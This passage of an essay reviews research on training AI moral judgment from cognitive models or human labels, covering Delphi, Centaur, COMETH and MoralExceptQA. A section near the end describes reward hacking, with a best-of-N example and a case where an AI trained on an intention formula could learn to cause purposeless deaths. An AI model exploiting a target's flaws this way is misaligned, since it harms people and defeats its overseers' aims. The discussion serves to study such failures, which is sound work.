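On small samples, the network was less accurate than the hybrid. As the sample grew, the hybrid's accuracy hardly changed, while the network's rose until it was ahead, as expected from the trade-off. But its final lead over the original hybrid was only 1.2 percentage points. For this task, a model with 22 numbers was nearly as accurate as a network trained on millions of decisions.

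The last row is meant as an upper bound, but Agrawal and colleagues calculated it on the same answers it predicts. If only one person answered a dilemma, that person's answer is the most common one, so it counts as a correct prediction. The true upper bound for new answers is therefore probably below 80.4 per cent, and the network is probably closer to it than the table suggests. The bound also applies only to models that make the same prediction for everybody, so Kim and colleagues' model, which gives individuals their own weights, could in principle exceed it.

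### Repairing the theory with the network

The network's small lead meant that the theory was making some systematic mistakes. The usual way to find them is to look at the cases where theory and data are furthest apart. If each observation is the true value plus noise, $y=f(x)+\varepsilon$, and $g$ is the theory's prediction, the expected gap is

$$E\big[(y-g)^2\big] = E\big[(f-g)^2\big] + \sigma^2$$

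In a huge data set, the largest gaps are mostly the largest pieces of noise. Agrawal and colleagues therefore compared the theory with the network's prediction $\hat f$ instead:

$$E\big[(\hat f-g)^2\big] = E\big[(f-g)^2\big] + 2E\big[(f-g)(\hat f-f)\big] + E\big[(\hat f-f)^2\big]$$

The two extra terms depend on how wrong the network is. Once they add up to less than $\sigma^2$, the network is a better guide to the theory's mistakes than the raw data are. Nobody can check this directly, because $f$ is unknown, so Agrawal and colleagues took it as a sign that they had enough data when the network began to predict better than the theory.

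In the dilemma with the largest gap between theory and data, a car is heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, and could swerve into a dog and three cats. In the data, 99.4 per cent of 649 people let the car kill the humans. The theory predicted 11.5 per cent and the network 16.8 per cent. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11.3 and 25.5 per cent chose to kill the humans, so the theory was almost certainly right and the record wrong. Chance could hardly produce a figure of 99.4 per cent among 649 independent respondents, so the record may be faulty in some other way. A researcher who trusted the data would have made the theory worse by changing it to fit them.

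The largest gaps between theory and network were more informative. In one dilemma, the car will hit a person crossing illegally unless it swerves into an animal crossing legally. The theory predicted that 70 per cent of people would let the person die, but only 30 per cent did. In the theory, the combined penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally exceeded the difference in value between a human and an animal. Agrawal and colleagues added a feature that favours humans whenever the choice is between humans and animals.

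They then added similar features for age, sex, fitness, social status and the number of people in each group. Later rounds covered pregnant women and doctors, and combinations such as a car heading for humans crossing illegally when the alternative is to hit animals. When they also gave the first set of features to the network, it learned faster from small samples but did no better on large ones, apparently because it could learn those features from the data.

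Repeatedly adding features to a model may fit it to chance patterns in one data set, so Agrawal and colleagues preregistered three predictions and tested them on about 2,000 new participants.

The first concerned criminals, who are among the site's characters. The rule favouring humans over animals had worked badly for criminals, so they had needed a separate feature. In the new experiment, participants chose whether to save a dog or a human. They saved criminals 11 to 28 per cent less often than a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary man, and the difference was significant in all 18 comparisons.

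In another experiment, participants held illegal crossing against a group less if it contained only children than if an adult was with them. Three of the four expected differences were significant, and seven of the eight comparisons expected to show no difference showed none. In the remaining experiment, which used crossings without a signal, participants treated men and large people in the car's path almost as if they were crossing illegally, but were less inclined to treat women and athletes this way. All eight predictions held in this experiment.

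An AI trained on either the network or the repaired theory would learn to give criminals less protection. But in the repaired theory this is a named feature with a weight, so an engineer can find and delete it.

The repaired theory shows that a readable model can match a network once someone has described the cases as features. But Agrawal and colleagues needed a network trained on millions of labels to find out what their theory lacked, so their result doesn't show that theory can replace labels.

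The pattern seen with runaway cars also appears in choices between gambles. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected choices on almost 10,000 pairs of gambles, over 30 times as many as the largest earlier data set. A psychological model called BEAST predicted best on small samples, but an unconstrained network overtook it on large ones, predicting the majority's choice in 84.8 per cent of pairs. The researchers then built a model that switches between two classic ways of valuing money and two of weighing probabilities. It reached 84.2 per cent and needed less data than the network.

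### Labels with a head start

Agrawal and colleagues trained their network from random weights, using only dilemmas. Engineers now start with models already trained on enormous amounts of text, which changes how many labels they need.

The best-known system trained directly on moral labels is Delphi. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) took an 11-billion-parameter language model already trained on common-sense questions and trained it further on 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations. Delphi contains no theory of how people judge. Given a phrase such as "killing a bear", it returns a verdict ("it's wrong"). The verdict changes to "it's okay" if the bear is killed to save a child, and back to "it's wrong" if the bear is killed to please a child.

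Delphi matched the human labels on 92.8 per cent of situations left out of its training. It still matched them on 86.9 per cent when trained on only 0.1 per cent of the examples (fewer than 2,000 labels). If a cognitive model's main advantage is needing less data, pretraining has already removed much of it, at least for simple everyday acts.

GPT-4 scored 79.5 per cent on the same test, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that AI systems need explicit moral teaching. But GPT-4 saw none of the labels, and GPT-3, an older model, rose from 60.2 to 82.8 per cent when its prompt included some labelled examples. Part of Delphi's lead may therefore come from learning how these particular labellers answered rather than from better moral judgment.

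Critics also questioned the labels. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) points out that many of them aren't moral judgments. Delphi outputs "it's bad" for drinking soy milk if you are allergic to soy, which is medical advice, and "you shouldn't" for drinking coffee if you're Mormon, which is a religious rule. Jiang and colleagues defend the broad collection by citing psychologists who deny that there is a coherent line between moral and merely conventional norms. The labellers were also mostly educated, white Americans. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports another complaint, that Delphi's makers presented it as a source of moral judgments when it only represented those of its labellers.

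Delphi makes mistakes that people rarely make. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports Delphi's verdicts on buying Christmas presents for one's own children. Spending $15 was reasonable, $15,000 or $15 million was okay, and $15 billion was wasteful. The order makes sense but the threshold is absurdly high, presumably because few labellers judged a present worth millions. Jiang and colleagues also tested Delphi on 8,094 statements that a particular group has a basic right, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's output disagreed with 1.3 per cent of the statements overall, and with 6 per cent of those about groups defined by wealth or class.

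Delphi's developers built a version with explicit rules to handle odd cases. It splits a query such as "mass genocide for the greater good" into parts, gets Delphi's verdict on each part and on several paraphrases, and adds verdicts from written principles such as "do not kill". These verdicts may contradict each other, so the system looks for the answer that leaves the fewest conflicts. The rules raised accuracy by 3.7 per cent on deliberately difficult queries from Delphi's public website, where Delphi had few relevant labels, but lowered it by 2.0 per cent on ordinary held-out situations, where it had plenty.

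### Which acts count as alike

Besides a theory of the steps in moral judgment, engineers could build into an AI people's sense of which acts are similar. When someone learns that stealing sweets is wrong, what they conclude about another act depends on how similar it seems to stealing sweets. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2024) tests whether an AI learns people's values faster if it groups acts the way people do.

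Wynn and colleagues took 50 short descriptions of acts, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. People rated the morality of each act from 0 to 100 and judged how similar the acts were. The researchers also obtained similarity scores from a range of language models. A simple learning program then received one of these sets of similarity scores. It had 1,000 attempts at choosing among 25 of the acts and received the human morality rating after each attempt. It then had to choose among the other 25 acts without feedback.

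One of the learning methods they analyse predicts the ratings of new acts, $\hat y$, as

$$\hat y = K_*^{\top} K^{-1} y$$

where $y$ holds the ratings already seen, $K_*$ the similarities between new and old acts, and $K$ the similarities among the old acts. Roughly speaking, each new act gets a blend of the old ratings, with more weight on the acts it resembles. Suppose stealing sweets has a rating of 20 and returning a lost wallet has 95, and the new act is taking pens from the office. A learner that puts 80 per cent of the weight on the theft predicts 35. A learner that puts only 30 per cent there predicts 72.5, and will probably go and take the pens.

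Learners with more human-like similarities tended to choose acts with higher average moral ratings. The rank correlation between human-likeness and average rating was 0.36 during learning and 0.63 on the unseen acts. It rose to 0.77 when Wynn and colleagues measured human-likeness only on pairs of one seen and one unseen act, the pairs that $K_*$ describes.

A language model with more human-like similarities may simply be a better model, so they also shifted each model's similarities gradually towards the human ones, and performance improved for all of them. In a control experiment, they used similarities based on the length of the descriptions instead. A learner using these chose acts rated below 50 about 594 times in 1,000 attempts, compared with 38 for a learner using human similarities.

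The approach worked for most of the ten qualities Wynn and colleagues tested, including fairness and honesty. It failed on unseen acts when the learner had to predict how difficult an act would be, perhaps because difficulty depends on the person. When they gave the task to LLMs directly, almost none chose immoral acts, so human-likeness made little difference (a correlation of 0.10). The benefit is clear for simple learners, but the task was too easy to show how much modern LLMs would gain.

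### An LLM to read, a theory to judge

Delphi takes ordinary language as input, and the models from psychology have parts that people can interpret. Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine (2024) tried to combine these advantages in *Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment*, using GPT-4 to turn a story into features and a separate model to turn those features into a verdict.

They used MoralExceptQA, a set of 148 stories about breaking a rule. It includes the queue stories and the stories about Hank and his neighbour's property, along with a new rule against jumping into a pool in a way that splashes the children's paintings. For the property stories, the theory is a formula for the share of people who will accept what Hank does:

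$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma(\text{offer}-\beta\,\text{comp})}}$$

GPT-4 reads the story and fills in the stranger's offer and "comp", the cost of undoing the damage. The numbers $\gamma$ and $\beta$ set how strongly these two amounts affect the verdict. Kwon and colleagues tried several ways of dividing the work. In the table, "correct side" means that the prediction matched the majority's verdict, and "average error" is the average gap between the predicted and actual shares of people who accepted the act.

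| Who chose the features | Who filled them in | What gave the verdict | Correct side | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Nobody | GPT-4 alone | 84.3% | 0.29 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Regression | 83.3% | 0.10 |
| Psychologists | GPT-4 | Regression | 84.1% | 0.10 |
| Psychologists | GPT-4 | Psychologists' model | 84.1% | 0.11 |
| Psychologists | People | Psychologists' model | 88.1% | 0.08 |

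GPT-4 alone picked the correct side as often as any of the combinations that used its features, but its average error was almost three times as large. A prediction can be on the correct side and still have a large error. If 60 per cent of people accept an act, predictions of 65 per cent and 100 per cent are both on the correct side, but their errors are 0.05 and 0.40.

However, the regressions had an advantage over GPT-4 alone, because Kwon and colleagues fitted the regression weights to the human answers, while GPT-4 was given none. They also do not report keeping the stories used for testing separate from those used for fitting. Rescaling GPT-4's answers to fit the same labels might have removed much of its error without any theory.

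The regression rows allow a fairer comparison with the psychologists' models, because GPT-4 supplied the feature values in all of them. Replacing GPT-4's choice of features with the psychologists' choice gained less than one percentage point, or about one story. Replacing the regression with the psychologists' model gained nothing, although the pool stories had no such model and still used a regression. On this benchmark, splitting the case into features may have helped, but there is little sign that the psychological theory of how to combine them did.

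The result was different for the overfishing story. GPT-4 alone picked the correct side only half the time, with an average error of 0.44, and its answers didn't vary with the relevant features. When GPT-4 filled in the features and the universalization formula calculated the verdict, every prediction was on the correct side and the average error was 0.13. A regression that added up the features would fit poorly here, because the number of interested people matters only in relation to the threshold at which the fish die out. However, Levine and colleagues had developed the formula on this kind of story, and the version of GPT-4 dates from March 2023, so current LLMs may well account for the features it missed.

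When GPT-4 filled in the features, it placed the damage to the lake exactly at the story's threshold, while people's estimates began to fall before that point. Because the formula describes people, it predicted their verdicts better from their own less accurate estimates (average error 0.06) than from GPT-4's.

### Sixty per cent against thirty

A later system, COMETH, seems to show a much larger advantage over LLMs. In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 scenarios about six kinds of act, which 101 people labelled "blame", "neutral" or "support". COMETH matched the most common label about 60 per cent of the time, while LLMs that answered the question directly matched it about 30 per cent of the time.

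For each kind of act, COMETH sorts the 50 scenarios into groups that received similar mixtures of answers. An LLM then names features typical of each group, such as "late at night", and marks which scenarios have them. COMETH learns a weight for each feature, uses the weights to assign a new scenario to a group, and predicts that group's most common answer. For instance, 59 per cent of participants supported a farmer who shoots a stranger walking towards his barn at night, and COMETH puts this scenario in a group with mostly supportive answers. The LLM marked "armed attacker" as one of its features, although the scenario doesn't mention the stranger having a weapon.

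The features are readable, but COMETH is only loosely a cognitive model, since it doesn't model the steps people take to reach a verdict. The comparison is also uneven, because COMETH learned from the participants' answers and the LLMs had no access to them.

The 30 per cent figure has another problem. Llama 8B, one of the three LLMs, failed to give one of the three permitted answers in 20 to 55 per cent of cases, depending on the prompt. The detailed results average about 30 per cent only if such replies count as wrong. Qwen 80B, the largest of the three, always answered properly. These are its average scores alone and as part of COMETH:

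| Act | Qwen alone | COMETH with Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Euthanasia | 15% | 67% |
| Killing to protect | 54% | 91% |
| Stealing | 34% | 79% |
| Illegal protest | 62% | 54% |
| Lying to support someone | 59% | 35% |
| Lying out of self-interest | 44% | 31% |
| **All** | **45%** | **59%** |

The overall advantage shrinks to 14 points, and Qwen alone does better on three of the six acts. Random guessing would score about 33 per cent, so Qwen's 15 per cent on euthanasia means it consistently favoured a verdict most participants didn't share. A few labelled examples in the prompt might have corrected that.

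It's also unclear how new the test cases were to COMETH. When Morlat and colleagues learned the weights, they held back two scenarios at a time, but they don't say whether they also rebuilt the groups and features without those two. Some of the features for stealing are as specific as "fruit from stall" and "bicycle for transport". If a feature like that came from a test scenario, COMETH was built partly from the scenario it was tested on.

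A smaller test is closer to a fair comparison. Morlat and colleagues trained standard classifiers on a separate set of 50 scenarios about stealing to predict which group each scenario belonged to. COMETH's method was right 82 per cent of the time, and the best standard classifier 54 per cent. This suggests that COMETH's structure helps when there are only a few dozen examples, as we would expect from the trade-off. But the same doubt about held-out scenarios may apply, and the test didn't include an LLM trained on the labels.

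### The comparison nobody seems to have made

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have trained one AI directly on moral labels and another through a cognitive model fitted to the same labels, then compared how they behave. Existing studies compare predictions of people's verdicts, and in those involving LLMs, usually only one of the models being compared is given labels.

A fair study would start both AIs from the same pretrained model and set aside whole stories for testing before anyone chose features. It would also need a third AI, trained through an ordinary regression on the same features, because Kwon and colleagues' results suggest that a regression might do as well as the psychologists' model. Most importantly, researchers would need to repeat the comparison with, say, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 labels. If the cognitive model did better only with 100 labels, developers would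 have little reason to use it to predict verdicts on everyday acts, for which they can easily buy thousands of labels. It could still be useful for unusual cases, where labels are scarce.

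## What happens on cases unlike those the model was fitted to?

A case can be unusual in several ways. Its description may look familiar but mean something new, as when a story about closing a lift door on an elderly neighbour is changed to be about an elderly mosquito. It may come from an unfamiliar domain, or be one where following a rule would defeat the rule's purpose. It may also be an output that an AI learns to produce in training because the target scores it too highly. These problems need different remedies. A model that interprets descriptions better will distinguish the mosquito from the neighbour, and a better theory of rules may help in a new domain, but training will keep leading the AI to overrated outputs as long as the target's errors reward them.

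### Small edits that change the meaning

Schröder and colleagues rewrote their 30 moral scenarios to change the meaning while keeping most of the words. Some of their 374 American participants rated the originals, and the others rated the new versions. The LLMs GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur rated both. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) made Centaur by training Llama 3.1 70B to predict over 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments.

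On the same scale from −4 to 4, people rated closing the lift on the neighbour −2.36 and closing it on the mosquito 1.22. GPT-4o mini rated them −3.47 and −3.28. People gave a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners an average of 2.60, which fell to −1.35 when the prisoners were rightfully convicted. GPT-4o mini's rating went from 3.86 to 3.81. People's average rating changed sign on eight of the 30 items, and GPT-4o mini's changed sign on none of them.

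| | Correlation with people, original items | Correlation with people, reworded items | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

Centaur did no better than the Llama model it came from, so training on millions of human choices didn't help here.

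The fall in the correlations somewhat exaggerates the failure. The original acts were all clearly good or clearly bad, which makes a high correlation easy to get. All but two of the reworded ones were closer to neutral, and it is harder to put lukewarm cases in the right order. The ratings that barely moved are better evidence. (People may have skimmed too. They gave 1.76 to helping a man in a wheelchair "into a busy intersection", which suggests that some of them read "across".)

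These four LLMs are old, and nobody appears to have published a rerun with LLMs released in 2026. Current LLMs may well account for the mosquito. Schröder and colleagues note that larger models are less likely to confuse a word with its opposite. Results like these can also depend on the prompt. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) reports that even a prompt's formatting can change an LLM's output dramatically.

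This kind of test also needs a control, because a model that changed its verdict after every edit would look sensitive to meaning. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), an LLM rewrote people's accounts of real conflicts by removing a sentence, changing a trivial detail or switching the narrator, under instructions to keep the moral conflict the same. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten accounts and agreed that all of them kept it the same. A good target should change its verdict on the prisoners but keep it when only the narrator changes.

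A cognitive model has the same problem. If the LLM that fills in its features codes the lift story as "elderly victim, excluded on purpose", the model will rate the act as wrong even if its formula is perfect.

### Centaur on unfamiliar experiments

Binz and colleagues had run their own tests of how Centaur handles new material. They measured its errors by negative log-likelihood, which is lower the more probability a model gives to the choices people made. A model that predicted every choice correctly and with certainty would score 0, and one that treated two options as equally likely would score 0.69.

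| New experiment | Closest match | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A search for treasure by magic carpet | The same task with spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Repeated choices among three uncertain rewards | Choices between two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | None | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

The cognitive models in the last column were existing theories of each task, with their parameters fitted to the closest match. With a third option added, the cognitive model scored 0.98, while guessing would have scored 1.10. This is discouraging for anyone who expects explicit models to extrapolate better than LLMs. But Centaur had an advantage in this comparison because its training data also included similar tasks with more than three options. Binz and colleagues tested no cognitive model on logical reasoning because they couldn't see how to build one that would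 carry anything over from the other experiments.

They also report that Centaur predicted people well in six more kinds of experiment that were absent from its training, including one about moral decisions. These tests changed the task, whereas Schröder and colleagues changed the facts of the story by changing a few words, so a model can pass one kind of test and fail the other.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur was using the instructions on four tasks where it had done especially well. They deleted the instructions or replaced them with an order to answer "J" every time. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the cognitive models did on all four tasks. On two of them, it did so even when the input contained only the participant's earlier answers. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on statistical patterns in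 the answers, such as a tendency to repeat the last one.

However, Centaur was meant to predict participants' choices, and the records showed that they weren't pressing J every time, so it was right to disregard the false instruction to always press J. Centaur also predicted best with the true instructions, so it made some use of them. Still, the experiment shows that a good score on new participants can come largely from habits in their answers. A model used as a moral target can't rely on such habits, because it usually has to judge a single act with no record of earlier verdicts.

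No one seems to have replied directly to these critics. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, using a new collection of about 26 million responses from 208,021 people. On tasks outside its training, Centaur predicted people's responses better than the model it was built on, but the effect was small, averaging 0.28 standard deviations.

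The paper's main finding is that post-training made models worse at predicting what people do. In the Qwen family, the drop in accuracy grew from 0.02 standard deviations in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, even though the underlying base models kept improving. A 2026 assistant may therefore interpret a reworded scenario correctly but still predict poorly how people would rate it.

### Exceptions to rules

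In *When to Make Exceptions*, Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) designed MoralExceptQA, the set of 148 stories on which Kwon and colleagues tested GPT-4, to contain cases that training data would not. They took 66 stories about jumping a queue and 54 about Hank and his neighbour's property, and wrote 28 about an invented ban on "cannonballing" into a summer camp's pool. In some stories the ban protects the children's paintings from splashes, and in others it protects the children from noise while they paint. When the ban was about splashes, only 32 per cent of people would let a girl jump if she would make a big splash but no noise. When it was about noise, 70 per cent would let a girl jump to escape a bee.

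Jin and colleagues also tried to get an LLM, InstructGPT (a forerunner of ChatGPT), to reason the way people seem to. Their method, MoralCoT, asks the LLM a series of questions and adds each answer to the text before asking the next. The questions cover what the rule is for, whether this breach would defeat that purpose, and who would gain or lose. The last question is whether breaking the rule is OK, taking all this into account.

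The scores below are F1 scores out of 100, which take account of both the exceptions a model misses and those it wrongly allows.

| | Queue | Property | Pool | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 44.9 | 57.6 | 48.4 | 49.4 |
| Always "no" | 33.3 | 70.6 | 33.3 | 46.0 |
| InstructGPT | 42.4 | 70.0 | 50.5 | 53.9 |
| InstructGPT with MoralCoT | 62.1 | 70.7 | 54.0 | 64.5 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the queue stories. On the property stories, MoralCoT did no better than refusing every exception. On the invented rule, which is the best test of extrapolation, it gained 3.5 points, but rephrasing the prompt could change InstructGPT's score by more than that.

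When Jin and colleagues checked the intermediate answers, InstructGPT correctly judged whether an act fitted the rule's purpose 40 per cent of the time, against 37 per cent for random answers. That step should carry over to new rules, so whatever helped with queues probably wasn't an understanding of what queues are for. In the stories about the bathroom line, InstructGPT gave more similar verdicts to descriptions with more similar wording (a correlation of 0.90).

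These results are now mainly of historical interest. InstructGPT with MoralCoT matched the majority's verdict in 66 per cent of the stories. A few months later, GPT-4 reached 84 per cent without MoralCoT's psychological steps, so on these stories a better LLM improved accuracy more than a theory of how people make exceptions did.

### The same dilemma in a different light

Recent tests measure how much a verdict changes when the circumstances do. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, started from 302 dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule for a good reason. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The variations state the benefit ("to prevent greater loss of life"), describe the suffering vividly ("terrified screams"), or make the hostages the decision-maker's family, without changing the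 options or the number of people involved.

All three variations made nearly all of the 22 LLMs more willing to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. They had the same effect on the 132 people who judged 20 of the dilemmas. People responded most to family (12.2 points), then to suffering (10.5) and least to the stated benefit (8.3), while most of the LLMs responded most to the stated benefit.

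A model's agreement with people on the original dilemmas was a poor guide to whether its judgments shifted as theirs did when the dilemmas were changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, fell on the same side as people (for, against or divided) in half of the original dilemmas, but across dilemmas, the effect of mentioning family on its judgments barely correlated with the effect on people's (a rank correlation of 0.09). OpenHermes, a much smaller model, agreed with people on only 35 per cent of the originals, but its response to suffering matched theirs fairly well (0.61). With just 20 dilemmas, a correlation below about 0.45 could easily be due to chance, so the study can't rank the models reliably. It does show why a high score on a fixed set of cases is weak evidence of how a model will do on similar ones.

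Cognitive models would have their own difficulty with these variations. The 2015 model of intention by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues can account for family by valuing a brother above a stranger. But the screams and the remark about loss of life change none of its inputs, because the same people live or die as before, so it would predict no shift in two conditions where people's judgments shifted by 8 and 10 points. If the screams ought not to matter, an engineer might prefer that prediction, but it would still be wrong about how people judge.

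### What carries over to a new domain

A weighted list assigns a number to each feature in the cases it was fitted to, such as −0.4 for crossing on red, which is useless in a domain with no traffic lights. A model of causes or agreements uses quantities that exist in almost every domain, such as how much better or worse off each person would be.

In the invented fishing example, the lake's fish die out once seven people use the new hook, and universalization gives a 12 per cent chance of acceptance when 19 others would like to use it. If John fished instead in a larger lake that could withstand 40 hooks, the formula would include no loss and its prediction would rise to 88 per cent. A weighted list fitted to the first lake would still predict about 12 per cent, because it would reflect only that other people's interest counts against John.

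The same formula could in principle cover antibiotics, where one unnecessary course does no noticeable harm but millions breed resistant bacteria. Someone would still have to specify the consequences of widespread use, and the weight on losses that fits people's judgments about a summer's fishing may not fit their judgments about losing effective medicines.

Researchers have fitted separate models to judgments about trolleys, queues, lakes, kidneys and driverless cars, but nobody seems to have fitted one of these models in one moral domain and then used it to predict judgments in another without changing its parameters. Centaur's moral test comes closest, but Centaur is an LLM, not an explicit theory of moral judgment. The claim that cognitive models extrapolate across moral domains therefore rests on an argument about their structure.

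That argument assumes the model can represent everything that matters. In *Bounded Morality*, Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) describe what happens when it can't. They represent a moral situation as a network of everyone affected, and a limited reasoner's picture of it as a smaller network in which several individuals share one node. In their formal model, the reasoner has to treat everyone in a node identically. A reasoner with a single node for "patients" therefore can't favour one patient over another, however carefully it reasons.

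The same goes for acts. The formula for Hank's case takes in the stranger's offer and the cost of undoing the damage. Suppose the neighbour has already said no. The two amounts are unchanged, so the prediction is too. If a share $q$ of the cases used for fitting had a neighbour who refused, the best the formula can do is learn the average

$$\hat p = (1-q)\,p_0 + q\,p_1$$

where $p_0$ is the acceptance rate without a refusal and $p_1$ the rate with one. Say these are 70 and 10 per cent, and 1 case in 100 involved a refusal. The formula predicts 69.4 per cent for all of them and looks accurate. If an AI then works somewhere that owners usually refuse, the formula will overestimate acceptance by almost 60 points in most cases, and nothing in its output will signal a problem. A network trained on the full text could at least pick up the refusal, given enough examples.

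### Could any learned model match people everywhere?

Some critics think the search for such a model is hopeless. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues argue that no system can acquire human-like cognition by learning from data in any feasible amount of time. Schröder and colleagues cite this argument as a reason to think LLMs must respond differently from people to some inputs.

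The argument imagines an engineer who can draw as many examples of human behaviour as they like. The engineer has to find a program $A$, no longer than some limit, that satisfies

$$\Pr_{s}\big[A(s)\in B_s\big] \;\ge\; \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n)$$

Here $s$ is a situation described in $n$ symbols, $B$ is the set of possible behaviours, and $B_s$ is the set of human-like behaviours for $s$. The fraction is the success rate of random behaviour, so the program only has to beat chance by a margin $\epsilon(n)$, which may shrink as situations become more complex, though not too fast. The engineer's method also doesn't have to succeed every time.

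The proof then connects this task to a problem that complexity theorists regard as intractable. Someone receives a stream of examples, each a string of bits with a yes-or-no label, and must decide whether a short program predicts every label perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than chance. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. If the engineer had an efficient method, it would also solve this problem, because one could run it on the examples and check whether the resulting program beats chance. Since no efficient solution should exist, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the engineer's method can't exist either.

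Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds a gap in the proof's last step. The hard problem allows the examples to follow almost any pattern, including deliberately scrambled ones, but the engineer only needs a method that works on human behaviour, which is highly structured. The proof doesn't rule out a method that succeeds on human behaviour and fails on scrambled patterns. Guerzhoy points out that the same reasoning would "prove" that no program can learn to tell bright images from dark ones, which is an easy task.

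This objection seems right, and it leaves the original question open. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable. Even a repaired proof would do little to help us choose between cognitive models and labels, because it would cover any program learned from data, including a formula with fitted weights. It also wouldn't identify the situations in which a model fails. A good initial assumption about the pattern makes learning feasible in practice, and a theory of moral judgment is one way to supply it.

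### When training searches for the target's mistakes

The cases so far arise without anyone looking for them, but training can also lead to reward hacking, in which a system gets high scores by exploiting the target's mistakes. The more strongly the system is optimised for high scores, the more of those scores come from mistakes, which is called over-optimisation.

Suppose an AI drafts $N$ answers and keeps the one that the target scores highest. The true quality of ordinary answers follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their scores match their true quality exactly. But 1 answer in 1,000 contains a flaw that causes the target to give it a score of 10 when its true quality is −5.

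| Answers drafted | Chance that the chosen answer is flawed | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 7.5 | −2.0 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 10.0 | −5.0 |

The target judges 99.9 per cent of answers correctly, so a test on randomly chosen answers would probably miss the problem. A moderate search improves the AI, but a long one ruins it while the score keeps rising. Reinforcement learning runs the same risk because it also shifts the AI towards whatever has scored best, even though it doesn't draft 10,000 answers and pick one.

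An explicit model makes such mistakes easier for an engineer to find. Suppose someone applies the 2015 formula for intention and lives to an act that kills 1,000 people and saves nobody, where the observer is certain that the deaths were only a by-product. The intention term, with its weight of 0.8, is at its maximum of 0.89, and the lives term is practically 0, so the predicted chance that people call the act permissible is

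$$0.8 \times 0.89 + 0.2 \times 0 \approx 0.71$$

The ordinary switch case scores 0.87 if the observer is equally certain. Hardly anyone would rate the two acts so similarly. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues never meant the formula for such cases, but an AI trained to maximise this score could learn to cause any number of deaths as long as they served no purpose in its plan. Anyone who tries a large number in the formula will see the problem and can change the lives term. A neural reward model might have an equally serious flaw but no explicit formula in which people could find it.

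On the other hand, a short formula's mistakes affect many cases. This one affects every plan with foreseen but unintended deaths, so training would soon run into it. A neural reward model's mistakes may involve only peculiar phrases or combinations, which take longer to find. An engineer can also limit a formula to the range of its data and send every other case to a person, which would catch the case with 1,000 deaths. This check would miss the neighbour's refusal, because the formula has no input for it.

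For a chatbot, training could instead exploit errors made by the LLM that fills in the formula's features. Jin and colleagues asked InstructGPT how much money people would want in return for various kinds of damage. On a logarithmic scale, its errors were about two and a half times as large for the damage to Hank's neighbour as for a general list of acts. If the LLM underestimated how much a family would want for the mural their daughter painted, training would favour painting over it, even if the formula weighed offers against damage perfectly.

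## Do the models capture people's reasons or only their verdicts?

Suppose a member of a hospital committee gives a kidney to a father of two rather than a childless woman. When a colleague asks why, she says that the man will live longer with it. In fact she noticed his children first, and would have chosen him even if the woman stood to gain more years. The colleague agrees with the choice, but because the man has waited longer.

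Suppose a woman chooses who gets a kidney. She is influenced by whether a patient has children, but she explains her choice by life expectancy, and time spent waiting may be what justifies it. Each of these could be called the reason for her verdict. A model that predicts her next verdict has to capture the process that causes it. If engineers trained an AI on her explanation instead, it would give the next kidney to a childless patient with many years to gain, whom she would have passed over. Neither that process nor her explanation determines who ought to get the kidney.

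### Verdicts without explanations

In *Moral Dumbfounding* (2000), the psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy interviewed 30 students about several stories, some describing acts that seem wrong although nobody gets hurt. In the best known, a brother and sister sleep together once on holiday. They use two kinds of contraception, tell nobody what happened and feel closer afterwards. When students objected that a child might inherit a disability, the interviewer reminded them of the contraception. Many gave up one argument after another but still said the act was wrong, and some admitted that they couldn't explain why. If people keep a verdict after giving up every argument for it, those arguments probably didn't produce it.

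Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark*, objected that most people don't believe the story. They suspect that sex between siblings will do some damage, whatever the text says, which gives them a good reason to condemn it. Others think incest is wrong in itself. After setting both groups aside, Royzman and colleagues found hardly anyone who was dumbfounded.

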